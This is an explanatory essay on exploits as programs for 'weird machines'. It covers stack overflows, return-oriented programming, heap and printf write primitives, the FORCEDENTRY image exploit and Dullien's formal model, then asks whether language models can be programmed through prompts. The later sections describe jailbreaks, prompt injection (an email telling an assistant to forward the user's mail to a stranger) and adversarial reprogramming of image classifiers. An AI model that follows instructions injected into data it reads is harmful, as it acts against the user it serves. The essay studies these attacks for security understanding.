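# Exploits as programs for weird machines, and whether language models are easy ones to program

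## How exploits came to be seen as programs

An exploit is a sequence of one or more inputs, such as web requests, images or emails, that makes a computer system do something its builders meant it never to do. Since about 2009, a group of security researchers has described exploits as programs and what runs them as *weird machines*. A weird machine is the unintended computing device that appears when an attacker's input causes a program's own operations to run on states its designer never meant it to reach. *What are Weird Machines?*, a reference page hosted at Dartmouth College, traces the term to a 2009 talk.

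The idea that exploits are programs, along with most of its vocabulary, grew out of attacks on ordinary software, much of it written in C. It may also apply to large language models, since they read text and quite often follow the instructions in it. Whether a hostile prompt is a program for a weird machine, or only looks like one, depends on what the older attacks involved.

### From injected code to borrowed code

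A running program's memory is a long row of numbered cells, some holding its instructions and others its data. One region of data, the stack, keeps track of functions, the subroutines from which programmers build software. When one function calls another, the processor puts a return address on the stack, the location of the instruction where the caller should resume once the called function finishes. The called function also keeps its local variables on the stack, close to that address.

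Those variables often include a buffer, a block of adjacent memory cells that holds many items of the same type, such as the letters of a name. A buffer overflow happens when a program puts more into the buffer than it can hold. *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit*, Aleph One's 1996 article in the hacker magazine Phrack, taught a generation of attackers how this works. Its example program copies a long string of the letter A into a buffer with room for 16 characters, using strcpy, a standard C routine that does not check whether the text fits. The extra letters overwrite what lies beyond the buffer, including the return address. When the function finishes, the processor treats four of the A's as the address to return to, finds nothing usable there, and the program crashes.

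An attacker who replaces the A's with a chosen address controls where the processor goes next. In the classic attack, that address pointed back into the buffer, where the attacker had placed machine code. Hackers call this code shellcode because it usually opened a command shell. It is an early example of a payload, the part of an attack that specifies what the attacker wants done, as distinct from the part that makes the target do it.

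*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011), the essay that retold this history as a history of programming, points out that the target's own code carried out both decisive steps of the attack: strcpy copied the attacker's bytes over the return address, and the function's closing instructions made the processor jump to the address those bytes specified. The attacker supplied only the payload. The essay thus disagrees with the many readers who thought the shellcode, which they had to work hardest to understand, was the most important part of the attack.

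In 1997 a researcher known as Solar Designer showed that an attacker could avoid injecting code by pointing the return address at a function already in memory, usually one in libc, the standard C library that nearly every Unix program loads. The attacker only had to lay out the stack so that the function's arguments were in the right places. This got around a defence then being developed, under which a region of memory may be writable or executable but never both, so that injected data cannot run as code. Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues recount in *Return-Oriented Programming* that Solar Designer also wrote an early version of that defence.

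Borrowing one function from the target's code gives the attacker one action. Between 1999 and 2001, several people worked out how to chain borrowed functions together. Each borrowed piece ends in a return instruction, which takes the next address from the stack. Because the attacker has written the stack, the overflowing data determines which pieces of the target's code run and in what order. In October 2000, Gerardo Richarte announced on a mailing list that he could write "any program, or almost any program" in this form. Attacks came to use shorter and shorter snippets instead of whole functions, until *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) presented an attack on x86 processors that called no functions at all.

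The technique is now called return-oriented programming, and its basic unit is the gadget. Roemer and colleagues define a gadget as an arrangement of addresses and data on the stack that performs one well-defined task when invoked, such as loading a value or branching on a condition. Some of the snippets are instructions that no programmer wrote. On x86 processors, instructions vary in length and can begin at any byte, so a jump into the middle of one instruction yields a different one. Roemer and colleagues assembled full sets of gadgets on two very different processor designs and wrote a compiler that translates a high-level language into gadget chains. Their sets are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough memory and time.

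Roemer and colleagues note that Turing-completeness without injected code matters in practice only where nobody can change the memory protections, and they give a Sequoia voting machine and the iPhone as examples. On most systems, a short chain of borrowed code can make the operating system mark a region of memory as executable, and ordinary injected code can do the rest. Tran, Etheridge and colleagues (2011) argued in *On the Expressiveness of Return-into-libc Attacks* that the older method of borrowing whole library functions is also Turing-complete.

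### Two weird instructions

Bratus and colleagues call the borrowed pieces *weird instructions*. A weird instruction is any behaviour of the target that an attacker can trigger reliably and use as a programming primitive. It need not be a sequence of machine code. A processor is a set of circuits that act predictably when fed data in the right format, and any part of a program that acts predictably on crafted data can be used the same way. Two of their examples come from ordinary service routines.

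The first is a memory allocator. A program that cannot know in advance how much memory it will need gets chunks of memory from the allocator and frees them when it has finished. The chunks come from a region called the heap. Doug Lea's original allocator also kept its records in the heap, in a small header in front of each chunk. Free chunks formed a doubly linked list, in which each chunk's header held the addresses of the next and previous free chunks. To remove a chunk from the list, the allocator made its two neighbours point at each other. It read both addresses from the chunk's header and wrote each one to the location given by the other.

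Suppose the program has a heap overflow. The attacker's data run past the end of one chunk and into the header of the next, replacing both addresses. When the program later frees the damaged chunk, the allocator repairs its list as usual and writes four bytes of the attacker's choice at a location of the attacker's choice. Bratus and colleagues call this a "weird MOV instruction", after the x86 instruction that copies a value from one place to another. Unlike a real MOV, it requires the attacker to be able to cause both the overwrite and the freeing. Because the allocator repairs the list in both directions, each use also causes a second write that the attacker may not want.

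The other example involves printf, the C function that prints text from a template. For each placeholder in the template, printf takes the next argument from the stack and turns it into text. It does not check that the caller supplied an argument, so it takes whatever is in that position. For the placeholder %n, however, printf prints nothing and writes the number of characters printed so far to the address it has just taken from the stack. If a programmer passes a user's text to printf as the template, the user can include %n and so use printf as an instruction for writing to memory. The amount of text printed beforehand determines the number written, and the value at the corresponding position on the stack serves as the address.

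The allocator and printf have almost nothing in common as software, but an exploit writer can use either to write a chosen value to a chosen location. Hackers even gave the allocator's version a mnemonic like those used for processor instructions, aa4bmo, short for "almost arbitrary 4 bytes mirrored overwrite". The best reason to call such a write an instruction is that the rest of the exploit hardly depends on how the attacker obtained it.

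Weird instructions often work only when memory is laid out in a particular way. In 2007 Alexander Sotirov described "heap feng shui", a way of ordering requests for memory so that the allocator places the chunk that will overflow directly beside the object the attacker wants to corrupt. This lets the attacker produce on demand an arrangement that a programmer reading the source code would think very unlikely.

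### Exploits as proofs

For Bratus and colleagues, building an exploit takes three steps:

1. Identify structures in the target through which crafted input can change its internal state, for example by corrupting memory.
2. Reduce the effects of those structures to primitives that the attacker can isolate and control.
3. Combine inputs and primitives into a program that manipulates the target's computation as a whole.

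In 2011 they regarded the last two steps as a well-understood craft, but there was still no theory of how to find the structures in the first place. Thomas Dullien, better known to hackers as Halvar Flake, had suggested a possible starting point. In his account, a bug causes an explosion in the number of states the target can be in, and the weird machine consists of those extra states and the transitions between them that an attacker can reliably trigger. He later made this into a formal definition.

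The essay's boldest claim is that an exploit is a constructive proof, which in mathematics shows that something exists by producing it. A system's owners trust that it cannot perform certain computations. The exploit makes it perform one, and anyone who doubts the result can run the exploit. Bratus and colleagues call exploits "in a sense dual" to proofs of correctness, such as the proof that the code of seL4, an operating-system kernel, matches its specification. They mean "proof" seriously, though they also accept exploits that work only with some minimum probability.

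The claim holds up, within limits. A working exploit proves that a computation is possible, though even years of failed attempts can't rule one out. The exploit also proves only that the target can perform the computation it triggered. Bratus and colleagues count a crash, corrupted data and full control of the machine all as unforeseen computations, and they allow that the attacker may be programming the target literally or in "a broader sense". An input that crashes a server is a program only in the broader sense, and it is little evidence of what else the server could be made to compute.

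*How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, argues that a programmer's error is only one of many ways to reach the same weird machine, so fixing the error leaves the others available. According to the commentary, a few changes to hardware and compilers in the 1990s and 2000s seemed enough to eliminate most exploits, but exploits survived because they increasingly relied on features that worked as designed.

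If that is right, patching bugs one at a time is not enough, and input design also needs attention. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, treats the inputs a program accepts as a formal language and tries to keep that language simple enough to check. The organisers of the May 2026 LangSec workshop describe its starting point as the idea that any software that processes inputs is an interpreter and the inputs are its programs. The practical advice, which another LangSec page condenses into slogans, is to recognise the whole input as valid before acting on any of it, and to give input-handling code no more computing power than it needs. The second piece of advice has a mathematical basis. Bratus and colleagues note that an algorithm can decide whether two parsers are equivalent only while the language stays below a certain level of complexity. Above that level the problem is undecidable,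 and more programming effort is unlikely to help.

### A computer inside an image decoder

The iPhone exploit FORCEDENTRY is literally a program. In 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group that tracks spyware, captured the exploit, which had been used against a Saudi activist, and attributed it to NSO Group, a company that sells hacking tools to governments. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's security research team Project Zero, analyzed it. Until Apple fixed the flaw in September 2021, an attacker only had to send a message to the victim's phone number, and the victim did not have to click on anything.

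The message carried a file whose name ended in .gif. Apple's software automatically processed such files to make animated pictures loop, using an image library that ignores the file's name and infers the format from its contents. An attacker could therefore use any of more than 20 image formats. This file was really a PDF containing an image stream in JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s for black-and-white scans. A JBIG2 stream is a list of drawing commands. To save space, it can store one copy of a letter shape and reuse it wherever a similar shape occurs. Refinement commands then correct the differences by combining pixels with the logical operators AND, OR, XOR and XNOR.

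The bug was in how the decoder counted the symbols it would need. It kept the total in a 32-bit number, and NSO's file pushed the total past the largest value that number could hold, so it wrapped around to a small one. The decoder therefore reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. NSO aimed this overflow so that it replaced the recorded height of the page with an enormous value. The decoder used that height to check that drawing commands stayed within the page, so the commands could now read and write memory far outside it.

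The attackers could now alter memory, but they needed arithmetic to locate things in it. In a web browser they would have used JavaScript. JBIG2 has no scripting, and its decoder goes through the commands once, in order. But a refinement command that acts on a single bit is a logic gate. XOR with 1 gives NOT, and AND followed by NOT gives NAND, which is enough to build any digital circuit. With over 70,000 commands, NSO's developers defined a small computer with registers, a 64-bit adder and a comparator. They used it to search memory, do arithmetic and run the first operations of the attack's next stage.

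Beer and Groß describe this as slower than JavaScript but "fundamentally computationally equivalent", which was true for the attackers' purposes. Strictly, though, a list of gates that runs once from start to finish has no loops, so the length of the file limits how much it can compute. When somebody calls a system Turing-complete, they are describing what it can compute in principle, which may be more than any one input can make it compute.

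Not every sophisticated exploit contains such a machine, either. Beer and Groß (2022) call the JBIG2 stage a "powerful weird machine", but found that the next stage, which escaped the sandbox confining the image software, used only logic errors. A later NSO exploit also arrived through iMessage and attacked an image compression format, and its analyst at first expected another weird machine. He was "completely wrong", according to Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025). Researchers continue to describe new weird machines. In *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary features of the libraries that secure web connections together form a Turing-complete machine, though they offer only proof sketches and an attack on a server they built to be vulnerable.

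### Language models in brief

A large language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. To produce text, software repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, set during training. Ordinary use does not change them.

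The prompt is the text a model receives before it starts to write. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including the prompt and what it has written so far. In a typical product, the prompt contains the developer's instructions, the user's message, and perhaps documents, web pages or search results. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and the model processes everything as a single sequence.

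In-context learning is a model's ability to perform a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A capable model shown five film reviews, each followed by "good" or "bad", will usually label a sixth, even though nobody has written a program for sorting reviews. NSO's developers needed a memory bug to make an image decoder perform a new task from its input, whereas language models are sold for their ability to do this.

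A model trained only to predict text will continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore add safety training, which makes the model likely to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building weapons. Safety training adjusts the same weights the model uses for everything else, so it makes some outputs much less likely but does not add a separate check that every output must pass. Many developers also add separate filters around the model.

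A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training was meant to prevent. The attacker is usually the user, who is trying to get around the developer's rules. In a prompt injection, someone places text in data that a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. The user may then be the victim. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward all the others to a stranger. Forwarding email is an ordinary task, so safety training may give the model no reason to refuse.

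## A formal definition and a worked exploit

Defining an exploit as a program is useful only if the definition excludes some attacks. For years exploit writers relied on intuition and rarely wrote down what they knew. In a conference talk, *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, Dullien (2016) complained that people therefore made claims they could not settle, such as "It is just a single bit error, and hence not exploitable." A year later, Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* formally defined a weird state, a weird machine and an exploit. He tested the definitions on two small programs that do the same job, and argued that an attacker who can change a single bit of memory can exploit one but not the other.

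### The intended machine

A finite-state machine consists of a set of states and rules for moving between them. Each input takes the machine from its current state to the next and may also produce an output. Because real computers have finite memory, any program running on one fits this description, although the number of states is usually enormous.

In Dullien's account, a developer wants a particular finite-state machine, the intended machine, but has only a general-purpose processor, so the developer writes software that makes the processor imitate it. Developers rarely write down the intended machine in full. Dullien still needs the concept, and defines the machine as free of bugs, because identifying a flaw requires knowing what a flawless version would have done.

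His example is a server that keeps secrets. Each input is a pair of 32-bit numbers, a password and a secret, and the server follows three rules:

- If the password is new, neither number is zero and the server holds fewer than 5,000 pairs, it stores the pair.
- If it already holds the password, it prints the secret stored with it and deletes the pair. The second number in the input can then be anything except zero.
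- In all other cases it prints 0, which means an error.

The intended machine has one state for every possible set of stored pairs, and it starts in the state for the empty set.

A security property is a statement about the intended machine's behaviour that an attacker tries to make false. It is always true of the intended machine, so the attacker's only hope is that the software imitates that machine badly. For the server, the property is that nobody can get a secret without knowing or guessing its password. Dullien makes this precise with a game of the kind cryptographers use:

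1. The attacker prepares a machine that will read the server's outputs and choose inputs to send. The attacker may also prepare several and leave the choice among them to chance.
2. The defender picks a password and a secret at random.
3. The attacker's machine exchanges messages with the server for as many steps as the attacker likes. These are the setup steps.
4. The defender stores the password and secret on the server.
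5. The attacker's machine resumes for a further number of exploit steps.

The attacker wins if the defender's secret appears anywhere in the server's output. The server is secure if, for every attacker,

probability of winning ≤ (setup steps + exploit steps) / 2^32.

There are 2^32 possible 32-bit numbers, about 4.3 billion, so the bound is equivalent to one blind guess per step. A million steps give the attacker a chance of about 1 in 4,300. The attacker's machine can't contain the number because it is fixed before the defender chooses.

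### Sane, transitory and weird states

Dullien runs the server on a toy processor with 65,536 memory cells, each holding a 32-bit number. The processor can load constants, add and subtract, read and write cells, jump depending on whether a number is zero, read input and print output. The program sits outside this memory, so an attacker who corrupts memory can't change the instructions. A state of the processor consists of the contents of every cell, the program, and the line to be executed next.

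Two mappings connect these states to the intended machine. *Instantiation* maps each state of the intended machine to all the processor states that can represent it. There are usually many, because the members of a set have no order, but a computer has to store them in one. *Abstraction* maps a processor state to the intended state it represents. It is a partial mapping, since most arrangements of numbers in memory represent no intended state.

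Every processor state then falls into one of three groups:

- A *sane* state represents a state of the intended machine.
- A *transitory* state occurs partway through an intended step. From there the processor must reach the proper end of that step, whatever further input arrives, and before it prints anything. For example, the server may have written a new password into memory but not yet the secret that goes with it.
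- A *weird* state is any other state.

A mistake in the program is probably the most common way into a weird state, but Dullien also lists hardware faults and errors introduced when a program is copied or stored. One hardware fault is Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one row of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring rows. Xu (2022), in *Introduction*, a lecture on Dullien's paper at the University of Waterloo, attributes failures between specification and source code to the developer, those between source code and machine code to the compiler, and those between machine code and execution to the hardware.

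### What an attacker programs

Software usually has no means of detecting that the processor has entered a weird state, so it carries on. It handles the next input with code written for sane states, and this usually produces another weird state. Dullien defines the weird machine as the computing device that arises when the code imitating the intended machine's steps runs on weird states. Formally, both machines are 7-tuples, lists of seven parts:

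| Part | Password server as intended | Weird machine |
|---|---|---|
| States | One for each possible set of stored pairs | All weird states of the processor |
| Initial state | The empty set | The weird state the attacker enters first |
| Final states | None | All sane and transitory states |
| Input alphabet | Pairs of 32-bit numbers | The inputs the weird machine accepts, which may differ |
| Output alphabet | 32-bit numbers | The outputs it can produce, which may differ |
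| Transition function | Store a pair, delete a pair or change nothing | Whatever the same code does to a weird state |
| Output function | A stored secret or 0 | Whatever the same code prints in a weird state |

The weird machine stops when it reaches a sane or transitory state, because the software then goes back to imitating the intended machine.

Dullien calls a weird machine's input a program, so he has to show that sending input is a form of programming. We normally think of a program as a sequence of instructions that takes a computer from state to state, using input as data along the way. An outside observer, though, doesn't see the individual instructions, only an input arriving, the state changing, and another input arriving. The defender sees the code and the contents of memory as a program that operates on the input, while the attacker sees the input and the code as a program that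 operates on the contents of memory. Each side counts what it controls as part of the program, and Dullien finds no mathematical difference between the two views.

So an ordinary customer who stores and retrieves a secret is programming the server too. This is harmless as long as the developer intended every state the customer can reach. In a weird state, the same inputs may change memory in ways nobody planned.

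Dullien defines exploitation in three stages. During *setup*, the attacker brings the software into a suitable sane state. *Instantiation* moves it from there into a weird state. The attacker then *programs* the weird machine with further inputs until a security property fails. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that causes this failure. A single flaw probably allows infinitely many exploits.

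### One flipped bit

To compare two versions of the server, Dullien gives the attacker in the game one extra power. Once during the exploit steps, the attacker may stop the program at any point, flip one bit of memory and let it continue. The attacker chooses the bit, but can't touch the first seven cells, which stand in for the processor's registers. Dullien made this attacker unrealistically strong on purpose, since software that withstands it will also withstand weaker ones.

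One version of the server keeps its pairs in linked lists. Each record takes up three neighbouring cells, which hold a password, a secret and the address of the next record. One list holds the records in use and another the free ones. When the server frees a record, it writes the address of the first free record into the freed record's third cell, which puts the freed record at the front of the free list.

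Number the cells after the registers from 0. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The attacker stores three pairs, which fill cells 0 to 8. The defender's pair goes into the next record, with its password in cell 9 and its secret in cell 10. The first free record now begins at cell 12.
2. The attacker retrieves the third pair and then the second, which frees their records, and stores two new pairs in their place. One goes into cells 3 to 5 and the other into cells 6 to 8. The link in cell 5 now holds the number 6, the address of the second new record. Everything so far is legitimate use, and the server is in a sane state.
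3. The attacker flips the lowest bit of cell 5, which changes the 6 to a 7. The list now leads to the middle of a record. The server will read cells 7, 8 and 9 as if they were one record, with the attacker's own secret in the password position, a link in the secret position and the defender's password in the link position.
4. The attacker sends the number in cell 7 as a password. The server finds a match, prints the contents of cell 8 and frees the supposed record. To do so, it writes the address of the first free record, 12, into the link position. That position is cell 9, so 12 replaces the defender's password.
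5. The attacker sends 12 as a password, and the server prints the defender's secret.

These links follow Dullien's diagrams, but the paper's program listing puts new records at the front of the list, which would give different links.

The attacker has sent nine inputs. Blind guessing would have about a 1 in 477 million chance of succeeding in nine steps, while this attack works every time unless some of the numbers coincide. In the weird state, a request to retrieve a secret instead overwrites a password with a number the attacker knows. This resembles the trick on x86 processors of jumping into the middle of an instruction to get a different one.

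Meanwhile, the processor has followed the developer's program line by line. The attacker injected no code and never redirected the processor to another part of the program, so a defence that only checked the order of execution would not have detected the attack. Dullien suspects that attackers usually try to take control of the processor because they can then program it directly, using its well-documented instructions, instead of programming an awkward weird machine.

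### Why the array version is safe

The other version of the server keeps its pairs in an array of 5,000 slots, with two cells per slot. To store a pair, it scans from the beginning for a slot whose password cell is zero. To retrieve a secret, it scans for the password, sets that cell to zero and prints the secret. Each scan may cover all 5,000 slots, so a programmer would normally prefer the linked lists.

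Flipping one bit in an occupied slot can do only five things. Three of them lead to another sane state:

- A stored password changes by one bit.
- A stored secret changes by one bit.
- A password with a single 1 in its binary form becomes zero, which deletes the pair.

The other two lead to a weird state:

- Two slots end up with the same password.
- A slot ends up with a password but a secret of zero.

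The talk also covers bit flips in an empty slot. Either the server treats the slot as empty and later overwrites it, or someone who sends the right password gets a 0. Dullien calls this behaviour weird but says it violates no security property.

The proof shows that an attacker who cannot flip bits can imitate one who can. If a flip would change a password the attacker knows, the attacker can instead retrieve the secret and store it again under the changed password. If the attacker doesn't know the password, the changed version is just as hard to guess, so the flip doesn't help. A flip that changes a secret can be imitated in much the same way. The attacker can delete a pair whose password they know by retrieving it.

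The server puts each new pair in the first empty slot, which may not be the slot where the flip happened. The imitating attacker may therefore have to fill as many as 4,999 earlier slots with dummy pairs and then empty them again. This takes up to 9,998 extra inputs, which is why Dullien sets the limit at 10,000.

The weird states need different substitutes. A slot with a secret of zero can only make the server print 0, and the imitator can get a 0 at any time by sending an invalid pair. When two slots share a password, someone who sends it twice gets one secret and then the other. The imitator reproduces this with a password that neither side ever sends during the attack. Such a password must exist, because an attack that used every possible password would be so long that guessing would succeed anyway.

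Since the flip gives the attacker the equivalent of at most 10,000 extra steps, the attacker's chance of winning is at most (steps + 10,000) / 2^32. For an attack of nine steps, that is about 1 in 429,000. Dullien goes further and writes that the attacker "cannot get an advantage of even a single bit", meaning that the flip cannot even double the odds. The imitation supports this only for attacks of at least 10,000 steps, because in shorter ones the allowance of 10,000 exceeds the attacker's own steps. This gap matters little, because the probability is tiny either way.

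The result depends on assumptions about the server and the attacker as well as on the array. Dullien assumes that the server is secure when nobody corrupts its memory, and he leaves readers to confirm the list of possible flips by inspecting the code. The array program also uses addresses to access memory, but it keeps them in registers, which this attacker cannot reach. The proof covers only a single bit flip, so an attacker who can flip two bits may still be able to exploit the server.

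Within those limits, the comparison shows how correctness differs from unexploitability. A provably correct program contains no mistake that could lead to a weird state, but a hardware fault can still put it in one. In an unexploitable program, every weird state that a given attacker can reach leads harmlessly back to a sane one. Dullien suspects that indirection, where one memory cell holds the address of another, makes unexploitability hard to achieve. He suggests that researchers find out which data structures can withstand corruption and how much they slow programs down.

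### What makes a weird machine hard to judge

Dullien lists four properties of weird machines. The attack on the linked lists relies on the first, *input as instruction stream*. Every input makes the server carry out an operation, as on the intended machine, but the operation can now leave the server in an unsafe state.

*Unknown state space* means that nobody knows in advance how many weird states an attacker can reach or how they are connected. Both depend on the program and the first weird state. Dullien could check every possibility in the array server, but a large program may have many ways into weird states and a great many paths onward from each.

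The weird machine also has *unknown computational power*. How the developer implements an operation can affect that power as much as what the operation is for. The two password servers have the same intended machine, but only one gives the attacker anything useful. A more complicated intended machine does seem to give the attacker more to work with, because its operations become the attacker's instructions.

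Finally, a weird machine has an *emergent instruction set*. The attacker chooses the order of the instructions but not the instructions themselves, which come from the intended machine and the software imitating it. The instructions have definite effects, but the attacker has to work out what those are, and they are often very awkward to use. In his talk, Dullien compared the result to assembly language, the low-level notation for processor instructions, and said that attackers who return to the same target build libraries so they don't have to start from scratch.

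These unknowns help explain why experts misjudge bugs. Anyone who calls a bug unexploitable is claiming that no harmful program exists in a language nobody has fully worked out. Dullien gives examples from the Sendmail mail server, the Apache web server and random bit flips in hardware. In each, much of the security and computer science community was convinced that attackers could do nothing useful with the corrupted memory, until someone proved otherwise.

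### Why Turing-completeness is the wrong test

Researchers have often cited Turing-completeness as evidence that an attack technique is powerful. In a 2018 blog post, *Our misuse of "Turing completeness" and "weird machine" is harmful and confusing*, Dullien objects that this misuses a term with a precise meaning. Turing-completeness requires unlimited memory, which no real computer has. If we ignore that requirement, a single instruction that subtracts and then branches on the result is enough. Font renderers and JavaScript are also Turing-complete in this looser sense, and neither is an exploit. Even IMAP, a protocol for reading email, would qualify if the attacker's own computer did part of the work.

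The talk gives a more exact example of the same point. A developer could deliberately build a machine that simulates two counters, a design known to be Turing-complete. Its users could then run any computation they liked without violating a security property.

The attack on the password server shows the converse, since it needs no loops and hardly any arithmetic. The attacker wins because a short series of inputs reaches a state in which the defender's password is 12. For Dullien, exploitability depends on which states an attacker can reach by interacting with the target, and the way to demonstrate an attack's power is to violate a security property. A stronger demonstration would show that an attacker can violate every possible security property. Turing-complete computation can achieve that if it operates on arbitrary memory, but the danger then comes from the access to memory.

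This standard is stricter than the one used in much of the literature. Collins and colleagues write that making their proof sketches more rigorous, in the spirit of Dullien's more formal treatment, would mean encoding a universal Turing machine in the web security libraries and checking the encoding mechanically. That would still be a proof of Turing completeness, which Dullien considers beside the point.

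Dullien also complains that people call any surprising computation a weird machine, including computation by systems that are working as designed. The looser usage has survived. *What are Weird Machines?* lists a prizewinning 2021 paper in which researchers built logic gates from a processor's microarchitectural state, the internal conditions normally hidden from programs. Under Dullien's definition, those gates would count as a weird machine only if the processor had entered a state that corresponds to nothing in the intended machine.

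### Rival definitions

Dullien drew heavily on Vanegue's *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code* (2014). In proof-carrying code, an untrusted program arrives with a proof that it obeys a safety policy. The proof is hard to construct, but the computer receiving the program can check it easily. Vanegue objects that the proof establishes only that certain conditions hold at certain points, not that the program does nothing else in between. Two different programs can satisfy the same proof, a problem he calls proof aliasing, and an attacker can use the difference to perform extra operations.

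Vanegue locates the weird machine in those additional operations. He starts from a program's control-flow graph, a map of its blocks of instructions and the permitted routes between them. To form the weird control-flow graph, he adds the blocks an attacker could create by running only part of an existing one, for example by entering it halfway through. An attack makes progress if each step through this larger graph brings the values in memory closer to those the attacker wants.

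He wrote that a complete definition would need push-down automata, which are finite-state machines with a stack, because so many exploits corrupt the stack. It would also need machines that produce output, since an attacker often uses one run to learn an address and another to exploit it. Dullien adopted the idea of machines that exchange outputs and inputs as the basis of his security game, but he dropped the emphasis on control flow. The linked-list attack would be hard to describe in terms of unexpected control flow, because the program never leaves its expected routes.

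Vanegue also considers an ideal system in which only one program can satisfy each proof. An attacker could not add anything to a program without invalidating its proof. Compiler optimizations would also invalidate the proof, so he expects a practical system to accept groups of equivalent programs.

The most direct criticism of Dullien comes from *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* by Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019). They object that the intended machine is an underspecified model in a programmer's head, and that programmers rarely think in state machines. A state machine also hides the abstractions that programming languages use to protect data. They also say Dullien doesn't explain how the intended machine relates to the software or how to tell whether the software imitates it soundly.

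Their alternative starts with a compiler that translates a program from a high-level source language into a lower-level target language. The attacker supplies input or surrounding code for the translated program. This counts as an exploit if it makes the translated program behave in a way that nothing written in the source language could make the original program behave. The weird machine is the collection of behaviours that such exploits produce.

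One of their examples is a database query that takes a user's number and returns that user's record. The source program accepts only a whole number. The translated version pastes whatever text it receives into a database command, so crafted text can make it return every user's record. No whole number could make the source program do that, so the text is an exploit. Anyone can check this by comparing the two programs, without knowing what the developer intended.

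But the definition gives some odd results. Paykin and colleagues describe an attack on a C program in which a text one byte too long makes an error message reveal a secret password. They don't count it as an exploit, because other C code linked to the same program could have printed the same characters legitimately. Yet if the source language assumes unlimited memory, an input that makes the translated program run out of memory is an exploit.

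They also claim that earlier work counts harmless uses of undefined behaviour (operations for which the C standard guarantees no particular result) as exploits. This is hard to reconcile with Dullien's definition, under which such a use might put the processor in a weird state but is exploitation only if a security property fails.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) cites Dullien's definition as one of several attempts to formalise vulnerabilities, and proposes scoring a set of program states by the proportion that satisfy a security policy. This score would do little to distinguish the two password servers, because they differ in which states an attacker can reach from a weird state, and the score doesn't measure that.

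Paykin and colleagues treat the source program as the standard of correct behaviour, so they can't count a mistake already in it as a flaw. Dullien can count such mistakes because his standard is what the developer meant to build. But someone then has to specify what the developer meant, which is easy for a server with three rules and much harder for a language model.

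## The view that prompts program the model

Dullien's password server accepts only pairs of numbers. A language model reads any text at all, and companies sell it on the promise that it will do what the text asks. To program the server, an attacker needed a flipped bit. To program a model, it seems, an attacker only needs to write. The case for this view has three premises:

1. In-context learning turns text into new behaviour. A prompt can make a model carry out a task its developer never thought of.
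2. An attacker's text enters the model by the same channel as the developer's. Both become tokens in a single sequence.
3. The developer can't close that channel, or remove in-context learning, without losing the product.

If prompts program the model, anyone who can get text into the prompt would have a general programming interface, and the developer would have to leave it open. A language model would then be a weird machine that is unusually general and unusually easy to program.

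No author appears to have made the whole argument in these terms. It combines claims from several papers, each of which defends part of it. The closest statement of it is a 2018 remark about image classifiers.

Even if all three premises are true, an attacker who can program a model to do many things may still be unable to make it do what its safety training makes it refuse. Programming, in Dullien's sense, includes harmless use, such as an ordinary customer's use of the password server. The argument therefore also needs a reason to think that in-context learning can overcome safety training, and only one of the papers gives a detailed one.

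### A program made of pixels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker usually wants either one particular mistake or any mistake. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) wanted the model to perform a different task, without having to work out the answers themselves.

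They took six networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection. In the simplest test, the new task was to count squares. They placed a small picture containing one to ten squares in the middle of a larger image and filled the frame around it with a coloured pattern. The network could still answer only with an ImageNet label, so they used the first ten labels to stand for the numbers one to ten. "White shark" meant three and "ostrich" meant ten.

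Write f for the network, g for the attacker's task, h_in for the step that puts a small picture x in its frame, and h_out for the step that turns a label back into a number. The attacker wants a frame for which

h_out(f(h_in(x))) = g(x)

for every x. Elsayed and colleagues had access to the networks' weights and searched for the frame by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pattern in whatever direction makes the right labels more likely. The search has to happen only once. The same frame then works on pictures the search never used, so they call it a program.

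The reprogrammed networks counted correctly on 97.6% to 99.99% of 100,000 test images. With other frames, they read handwritten digits with 95% to 97.5% accuracy and sorted small photographs into ten categories with 59% to 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. They did just as well on digits whose pixels were scrambled, so they can't simply have been reusing an ability to recognise shapes. Adversarial training, a standard defence that adds adversarial examples to the training data, made almost no difference in the one network that had it.

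Training itself seemed to matter more. Five of six networks with random weights reached only 10% to 45% accuracy on the digits, though the sixth reached 93%. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) still treats the role of training as a central question, and mentions that the five may have failed because their random weights were poorly scaled.

A frame of this kind has to change how the network treats the picture inside it. In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the frame adds the same amount whatever picture it surrounds. It can bias the answer but can't change how the model treats the picture. Elsayed and colleagues point out that reprogramming therefore depends on the nonlinear behaviour of real networks. Whether an input changes how the model treats other inputs is a useful test of whether it deserves to be called a program, because an input that always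 produces the same output would fail it.

Their paper also describes adversarial reprogramming as an example of neural networks "behaving like weird machines", though it notes that the attacker doesn't gain access to the host computer. Adversarial reprogramming supports the idea that input alone can give a fixed network a new task, but the other premises don't apply. An image classifier takes no instructions from its developer through its input, and nobody buys one to reprogram it.

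In a later survey, *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025) treat adversarial reprogramming and in-context learning as versions of the same method, since both redirect a fixed network through its inputs and outputs. They argue that the sensitivity to input that makes adversarial examples possible also makes a model adaptable, though the new task has to fit the features the network has already learned. The two methods differ greatly for an attacker, because Elsayed and colleagues needed the weights and an automated search to find a pattern that no person could read or write, while a prompt can be written as a sentence.

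### Programming in English

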